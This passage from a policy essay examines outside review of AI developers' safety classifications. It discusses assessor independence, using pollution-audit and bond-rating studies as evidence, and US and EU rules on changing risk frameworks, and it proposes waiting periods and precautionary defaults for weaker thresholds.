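Even limited reviews have been useful. After examining the February report, METR said it would probably have rejected the low-risk conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no reports that the model had automated research after its release. METR also published a second version of its review in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections to the report. An internal reviewer might have found the same faults, but the public would probably not have heard about them.

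In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company's chief executive has since called for a law on advanced AI. The five principles that Amodei (2026) proposes for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. On classification, Anthropic's policy goes further and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough.

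### When the assessor depends on the company

Using an outside assessor that the company chooses and pays may be little better than letting the company classify itself. The best measured evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

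Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. This was false reporting, whereas the Japanese study of car weights had shown redesign.

For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports that a plant complied fell by about 80 percent, and the plants reduced their emissions. Since the two groups of plants had no other reason to differ, this is strong evidence that the arrangements between companies and auditors affect the results. Because the researchers made several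 changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Evidence from credit ratings points the same way, with less certainty. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds by Moody's, which began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's, which began in 1974. Between those years, Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too. This shows that who paid affected the ratings, but not which agency's ratings were more accurate.

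An AI regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would choose the assessor, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. But a pollution reading comes from an instrument, so a large gap between two readings taken close together is good evidence that one is false. An AI level often depends on judgement. If Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed only weakly about what an agent can do, a second assessor's disagreement would not prove the first dishonest. Repeat checks will work best on narrow facts, such as whether an agent can run without approval or how many test problems a model solved.

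Even an assessor that charges nothing depends on the company for future access. Anthropic's rules partly address this by excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. But independence rules may be hard to apply. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet its list of evaluators includes the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since late 2025.

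The practical objection to outside review is that very few people can do it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but exempts a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This exception is reasonable, but it gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly.

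Assigning assessors at random achieves little if only two teams can do the job. Regulators could reserve scarce assessors for models near a threshold, where they matter most, and use cheaper checks for clear cases. They could also divide the work among assessors. Anthropic now allows different reviewers to take different sections of a report, so a biologist need not assess claims about automated research. In the longer run, a common fund would help by giving new assessors a steady income that no single developer could withdraw.

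### Laws on changing a framework

A company that writes the definition of a level can also change it, and even an honest assessor can only apply the version in force. Three sets of rules now deal with such changes.

| Rule | What a company must do | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a materially changed framework with a justification | 30 days after the change | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
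| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments based on California's law | 30 days after the change | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Record how and why the framework changed, and send it to the EU's AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the change | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act | Voluntary, with the Commission able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026 |

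For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU fine of 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the EU fine is for breaking the AI Act, and a company that departs from the Code may try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The European rule also requires companies to inform the regulator first, while the American rules require them to inform the public.

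None of the three requires advance notice or a regulator's consent. A company can adopt a weaker threshold, classify a model under it and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. If California's law had applied then, Anthropic could have published its reasons as late as 22 days after the launch. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and commits the company to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect.

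If a company keeps the framework that the law covers separate from its better-known safety policy, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do, a change to the policy may not count as a change to the framework. The California Attorney General could dispute that, but the companies would have a serious argument.

### Slowing down a weaker definition

A waiting period would close the gap between a change and its explanation. For example, a company might have to announce a weaker definition 60 days before using it, but be free to adopt a stricter one at once. Under that rule, Anthropic's older security standard would still have applied when Opus 4 was ready. Anthropic could have delayed the launch, or released the model and said openly that it did not meet one part of the standard. The public would have learned more from either choice than it did from a revised footnote.

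Companies would argue about which changes weaken a threshold. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, it lowered the amount of damage required but narrowed the kind of help that counts. Applying both the old and new wordings during the waiting period would avoid the argument. A model that meets either one would be over the threshold, so the company would gain nothing by describing a mixed change as a clarification.

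Classifying models under both wordings would be worth doing even without a waiting period. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold as reworded in May. Significant help was enough to meet the February threshold, though only if it was help with a more destructive weapon. A reader who sees only "threshold not met" can't tell whether the models are weaker than feared or the wording has changed. A second line giving the result under the old wording would make this clear, and adding it would take little work while staff still have the test results. The company could stop after a year or two, when the old tests may be too easy to be informative.

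The other rule is that if a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a level, the model gets that level's safeguards until better evidence arrives. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 and OpenAI did part of it with Astra, but OpenAI did the opposite when it lacked good tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy. A fixed default would stop a company from choosing, case by case, whether missing evidence counts for or against it. It would also remove a reason to run weak tests, since an unclear result would no longer lead to the lower level.

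Whether the default is justified depends on the stakes. If safeguards cost 8 million dollars and would prevent 400 million dollars of harm from a model that is over the threshold, they pay for themselves once the chance that it is over exceeds 2 percent. The calculation changes greatly if the higher level requires a pause of several years. Tests may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability for most of that time, and a developer that expects an inconclusive result will put great pressure on its testers to avoid it. The default therefore suits safeguards that a company can install and later remove. For a pause, a better rule would be to apply every lesser safeguard at once and give an outside body a fixed period to decide whether the pause is needed.

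The main objection to all these rules is that they preserve mistakes. Anthropic's first policy specified details such as how much computing power testers should use for elicitation, and the company found that such methods can become outdated as research advances. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be much stricter than the danger justified. If a board or regulator had to approve every new test, evaluators would have to keep using poor ones for months.

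This is a good argument against locking the tests, but a weaker one against locking the threshold for a short time. A company could improve its tests whenever it liked, as long as they still measured the same thing. If the threshold is wrong, a 60-day wait limits the harm, and the wait would not apply to a correction that makes the threshold stricter. The rules could also let an outside reviewer shorten the wait when the company identifies a case that the old wording plainly gets wrong. Anthropic's July 2026 revision might have qualified, since the company gave such a case. The removal of the junior researcher threshold that February would have been less likely to qualify, because the company never explained why that ability should no longer count.
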